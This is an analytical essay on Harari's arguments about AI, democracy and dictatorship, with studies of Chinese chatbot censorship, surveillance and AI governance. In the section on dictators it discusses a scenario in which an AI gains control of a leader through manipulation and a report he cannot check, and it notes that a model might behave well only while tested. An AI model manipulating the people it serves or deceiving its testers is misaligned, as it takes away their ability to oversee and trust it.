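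### "It can't be a coincidence"

Harari thinks the damage has already begun. He told Bremmer that people have the most sophisticated information technology in history and can no longer talk with each other, and that "it can't be a coincidence". But it easily could be, because in almost any year since Gutenberg, people have had the most sophisticated information technology up to that time. Any breakdown in conversation would therefore coincide with it, as the American Civil War did with the telegraph in 1861.

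Later that evening, Harari was more careful about a related question, saying he did not really know why conservative parties in so many countries had turned against their own institutions. He rejected globalisation as the explanation because Brazil, India and Poland had benefited from it and showed the same pattern. Social media could be the explanation, since all three countries have it, but so could many other things that happened everywhere at about the same time. To show that social media was responsible, he would have to compare places that adopted it earlier or later, or people who used it more or less.

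Harari's evidence is also about a different technology. The breakdown he describes was under way before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so at most it is evidence of harm from social media feeds. We can't infer from it what bots that hold conversations will do.

### Banning fake humans

Harari did not propose a ban on bots at the 92nd Street Y, but six months later, on *Amanpour and Company*, he said governments should "ban fake humans" and make companies liable for what their algorithms do. His example was a story on Twitter that draws people in because it seems to interest many others, when most of the traffic comes from bots. He did not object to AI taking part in a conversation openly.

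Some laws now go part of the way. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In the United States, the rules vary by state. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026, it has also required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI to users who might otherwise take it for human.

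Such labels do little to make a bot less persuasive. In the week before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an unlabelled chatbot, which moved opinion by 12.6 points, with one that carried a prominent AI label, which moved it by 13.1. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, reports a similar result for written messages in an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans.

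Labelling a bot as an AI might even make it more persuasive. Harari said that arguing with a bot is a waste of time because it will never change its opinion, and most people seem to agree. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI saw less point in trying to convince it, so they argued back less and were persuaded more.

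Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points when they also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor. They acknowledge a weakness, which is that the disclosure depends on what the bot's operator reports.

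Harari's Twitter example gives the better argument for his ban. People in a democracy need some idea of how many of their fellow citizens hold a view, and a thousand bots that pass for people can make a fringe opinion look popular without persuading anyone. Labels would help, since readers could leave the bots out of the count. But an operator who wants to fake popular support has good reason to leave the label off, and may be in a country where the EU and California can do little about it.

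## Dictators, China and the rivalry between states

Harari told Bremmer that if AI makes democracy impossible, nobody knows what will replace it, because dictatorships are "in big, big trouble" too. He thought their problem might be even worse.

### A subordinate nobody can frighten

Harari says that a dictator's biggest problem is controlling his own subordinates, and that fear has always been the best tool for it. A dictator never wants a subordinate more powerful than himself. An AI could become one, and he couldn't frighten it by threatening to send it to the Gulag or kill its family.

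In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about *Nexus* with the Romanian news site Spotmedia, Harari says that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, but all of them had reason to fear their own subordinates. Nikita Khrushchev, for example, lost power to his colleagues in 1964.

Harari calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield" because an AI could take over from them by manipulation, without force. In the United States, he says, an AI that learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship it has to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". *Nexus* imagines a security algorithm that wakes the Great Leader at four in the morning, reports that the defence minister is planning a coup, and offers to kill the minister. If the leader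 agrees without being able to check the report, the algorithm controls him.

This is a better argument than the one about the Gulag because it rests on who controls the leader's information. A ruler who has jailed the independent judges and journalists has nobody left to ask about the minister. The comparison with democracy is weaker. Congress, the courts and the newspapers can correct a president's mistakes only if they get their information from separate sources. If their staffs all ask the same two or three AI models, whatever misleads the president may mislead them too.

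The Gulag argument leaves out why dictators need fear. A general can hide his ambitions, and nobody can copy him to see what the copy does when offered a chance to rebel. Engineers can do this with a model. They can test it with thousands of questions before release, retrain it if the answers displease the party, filter its replies and switch it off. None of these methods is perfect, and a capable system might behave well only while somebody is testing it. The dictator would also depend on the engineers, but he can use fear to control them.

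*Nexus* points out one difficulty with retraining. Russia's constitution guarantees freedom of thought and speech. Russians know not to take this literally, but a chatbot told to follow Russian law might. A dictatorship would have to make explicit, in its chatbots' instructions, the unwritten rules that its citizens already understand.

### China's rules

When Harari described the dictator's problem, Bremmer said it was one reason the Chinese regulate AI so much more strictly. "Yeah, they're terrified," Harari replied, and Bremmer agreed. Neither man named a rule or said exactly what China's rulers were afraid of.

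China's main rules on chatbots at the time were the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The political scientists Pan and Xu (2026) summarise them in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before the public can use it. In 2024, 238 services completed registration.

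The companies do the censoring themselves, and the CAC audits them and can fine them or shut them down. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material. Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated content. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 brought AI into the Cybersecurity Law for the first time.

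These rules are mostly about what AI might say to people and what people might do afterwards, which fits half of Harari's argument. He asked what a dictator could do to an AI that goes against the party line or tries to take power. The Interim Measures deal at length with the party line, but they are poor evidence that the Communist Party expects an AI to overthrow it. The party worried about public opinion and mobilisation long before it regulated chatbots.

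### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100 separate conversations with nearly every model. They had compiled the questions in June 2023 from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The highest rate for an American model was 2.8 per cent.

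One Chinese model gave an answer worse than a refusal, describing Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions on the rocks nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Asking in English did not remove most of the difference, so learning from censored text is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the Chinese models' behavior. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weak technology can't explain it either. ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least of the four. Pan and Xu acknowledge that its academic origins might also explain this, and that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the censorship.

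In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political request, changing only whether it concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also less likely to help organise people than to express a political opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media similarly tolerated a good deal of harsh criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

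The controls work even if the model itself would answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent DeepSeek 646 sensitive topics through its programming interface in early 2025. For some topics, DeepSeek returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". But Liu and colleagues found that the restrictions were not hardest to get around in the models that refused most. Some models also refused harmless criticism that Chinese social media censors might have allowed.

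So a state can keep most users away from most forbidden answers by frightening only the companies. It has less power over an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify, because it can't recall the copies even if it closes the company's website. All this evidence comes from chatbots that answer questions, so it doesn't settle whether a state could control an AI that ran its police or advised its leader, the case that worries Harari most.

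### Cameras and unrest

Police forces have for years used another kind of AI, facial recognition, with results that should help a dictator. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts, including about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

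It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as though cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. On days when people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether a protest breaks out elsewhere. The researchers could therefore test whether the same favourable weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

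An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, while cameras without the software made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest significantly, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. The estimate for AI alone is fairly imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

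One of their smaller findings is that a year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. A dictator who needs fewer officers on the street has fewer subordinates who might refuse an order to break up a crowd. AI may therefore ease the problem that Harari says it makes worse.

Harari accepts part of this. He told Spotmedia that the Securitate, communist Romania's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers and still couldn't watch everybody all the time, whereas a future dictator could leave the job to cameras, phones and AI. In Iran, he said, cameras already identify women who drive without a hijab, and the authorities may confiscate their cars. He also thinks AI could make a centralised state like the Soviet Union work better than a decentralised one, because human officials in Moscow could never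 process all the information they received. Dictators' gains from AI can already be measured, while their special weakness is still a prediction, though a reasonable one if they start to rely on AI for advice as well as surveillance.

### Ukraine and the rule against conquest

The interview does not discuss competition between the United States and China in AI. China's AI comes up only in the exchange about regulation. Harari's one general claim about governing AI is that, like climate change, it is too big for any single nation. If people keep thinking in terms of us versus them, he said, "we can win all the battles, we will lose the big war". His other geopolitical argument is about Ukraine.

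He said the most important rule of the international order since the Second World War was that a country could not conquer and annex its neighbour just because it was stronger. Empires had done so for thousands of years, and spent at least half their budgets on soldiers, forts and warships. By the early 21st century, governments worldwide were spending about 7 per cent of their budgets on the military and 10 per cent on healthcare, because most of them felt safe. He said that if Russia won in Ukraine, other leaders would copy Vladimir Putin. Every country would then have to rely on force, and each one that armed itself would frighten its neighbours into doing the same.

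When Harari suggested that Venezuela might invade Guyana, Bremmer objected that the border was hard to cross and that Britain had sent a ship. Harari replied that he was talking about the principle. He also suggested that the Third World War might have begun on 24 February 2022 without anybody knowing it yet. He compared this to May 1941, when people in New York or Hiroshima did not think they were living through the Second World War.

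The budget figures exaggerate how much the rule achieved. The Roman and Ottoman empires had no national health service and few schools to pay for, so the military took a large share of a small budget. That share would have fallen as governments took on pensions, hospitals and education, even if they had felt no safer. States also broke the rule before 2022, as when Indonesia annexed East Timor and Russia annexed Crimea. And Harari said earlier in the same podcast that military budgets were already "skyrocketing", so the change he feared was under way without a Russian victory. But states rarely try to take over a country as large as Ukraine, and Ukraine's neighbours have good reason to care whether the attempt succeeds.

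Harari did not connect the war to AI, but a more violent world would make the international rules he wants for AI much harder to negotiate. A government that fears invasion will not readily give up a weapon that its neighbour may be building in secret.

### The Silicon Curtain

*Nexus* discusses the rivalry between states, which the interview leaves out. Harari warns of a "Silicon Curtain" made of chips and computer code, named after the Iron Curtain that divided Europe in the Cold War. The code in your phone determines which side you live on, which algorithms influence you and where your data goes.

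The division begins with separate products. China blocks Google and Facebook and has its own search engines and social networks, while the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, which gives Chinese companies a reason to design their own. Each side then trains its AI on data from different users and under different laws. Harari expects people's habits and beliefs to diverge too, until the two sides disagree about basic questions such as whether a person's online identity matters more than the body. Cold War rivals at least used similar technology and understood each other's weapons. Two societies that learn about the world through incompatible AI systems might find it harder to agree on what the dangers are.

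He also uses the phrase for a barrier between all humans and the AI systems that make decisions about them. This sense is closer to what he told Spotmedia about people "cocooned inside the dreams of an alien intelligence". He found some hope in that danger because it threatens Chinese and Americans alike, giving them a common interest in preventing it.

### Data colonialism

Most countries will lead neither sphere, and Harari thinks they risk becoming data colonies. In the 19th century, industrial powers took raw cotton from places such as India and Egypt and sold back finished cloth. Now the raw material is data, which moves from Malaysia to San Francisco or Beijing almost instantly. Companies there use it to train algorithms, sell the results back and keep most of the profit and power. Empires once needed gunboats to control a distant country, but Harari asks how independent a country would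 be if somebody abroad knew every illness, affair and bribe of its politicians, journalists and officers.

Data is not quite like cotton, because a bale shipped to Manchester is gone from India, while a hospital that sends its records abroad still has them. A country can still use its data to build something of its own, if it has the money and the engineers. The argument about blackmail is stronger, since someone can use a secret against its owner even if the owner still has a copy.

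Trade in surveillance technology gives the idea some support. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies were about three times as likely to begin exporting after a first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Their paper lists 176 export deals in all, and their sources include a Huawei "safe city" project in Laos. But German and Israeli companies appear in the same records, so a government buying surveillance technology has more than two suppliers to choose from. Buying a camera system from a foreign company also doesn't prove that the company's government sees the pictures.

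### Bremmer's view: companies beside states

Bremmer had a more detailed position on AI than his questions to Harari suggested. In August 2023 he and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, published *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that the world was becoming "technopolar", meaning that technology companies hold the kind of power in their digital domains that once belonged to states. A few companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in the country exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

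Bremmer and Suleyman name five principles for governing AI:

- **Precautionary:** prevent the worst harms before they happen, and make developers prove that their systems are safe.
- **Agile:** change the rules as fast as the technology changes.
- **Inclusive:** bring companies, scientists and civil society into the negotiations, though states keep the final veto.
- **Impermeable:** leave no gaps, since one dangerous model from one careless country could harm everybody.
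- **Targeted:** use different tools for different risks.

The fourth principle gives a reason for Harari's claim that one nation can't regulate AI. Every country's emissions cuts help a little with climate change, but Bremmer and Suleyman think AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, because software is easy to copy and steal.

Bremmer and Suleyman also propose three international bodies. One would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Another would manage the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, with arms-control methods such as monitoring chips and data centres. A "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the body that monitors global finance, would respond to emergencies and could have dangerous open models taken down. Taking a model down looks unworkable once thousands of people have downloaded it, and Bremmer and Suleyman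 concede elsewhere in the article that governments can do little to stop models from spreading. As the head of an AI company, Suleyman also has an interest in concluding that AI companies should help make the rules, although it is hard to see how rules could work without them.

On China, Bremmer and Suleyman are closer to Harari's critics than to Harari. They think AI will probably weaken state power in the West, but that China may keep control because it has tied its technology companies to the state. They also say that Washington and Beijing fear losing the race more than any threat from AI to their own authority. If so, "terrified" better describes how Beijing feels about American AI than how it feels about its own.

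### How divided the world is in late 2026

Chips fit the idea of a Silicon Curtain best. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the restrictions are tight enough to make smuggling profitable. Smuggling weakens the barrier, but people would have no reason to do it if the barrier did not exist. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

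AI models openly cross the divide between rival states. The best open-weight models are Chinese, only some months behind the leading American ones, and a developer in Nairobi or Chicago can run them without asking either government. A country that runs one on its own computers can keep its data at home, which weakens the mechanism of data colonialism, but it may import some political restrictions with the model. Pan and Xu mention GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on a model from China's Alibaba, which raised concerns about censorship in a field far from Chinese politics.

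A downloaded model keeps the restrictions it learned in training, but not the filters on the developer's own service. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 accurate claims that are critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political subject, while models from two Chinese labs showed signs of censorship. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that China's information controls also affect American models through their training data, though with no evidence that Beijing manipulated them deliberately. Because American models can learn from Chinese state media and American products can contain Chinese models, the two information spheres are less separate than Harari expected.

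Sebastian Mallaby argued on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the rivalry may depend more on which country adopts AI across its economy than on which has the best model. Both countries could do that at once, so the race would be less winner-take-all than Bremmer and Suleyman say the two governments believe.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The agreement includes companies alongside states, much as Bremmer and Suleyman had recommended. But the United States, China,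 Google and Meta did not sign, so it is far from impermeable.

Two weeks later, António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The United Nations already has a scientific panel on AI, which resembles the first of Bremmer and Suleyman's three bodies. The second, a system for managing the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, would be much harder to create, because each government would have to let somebody check its chips and data centres.
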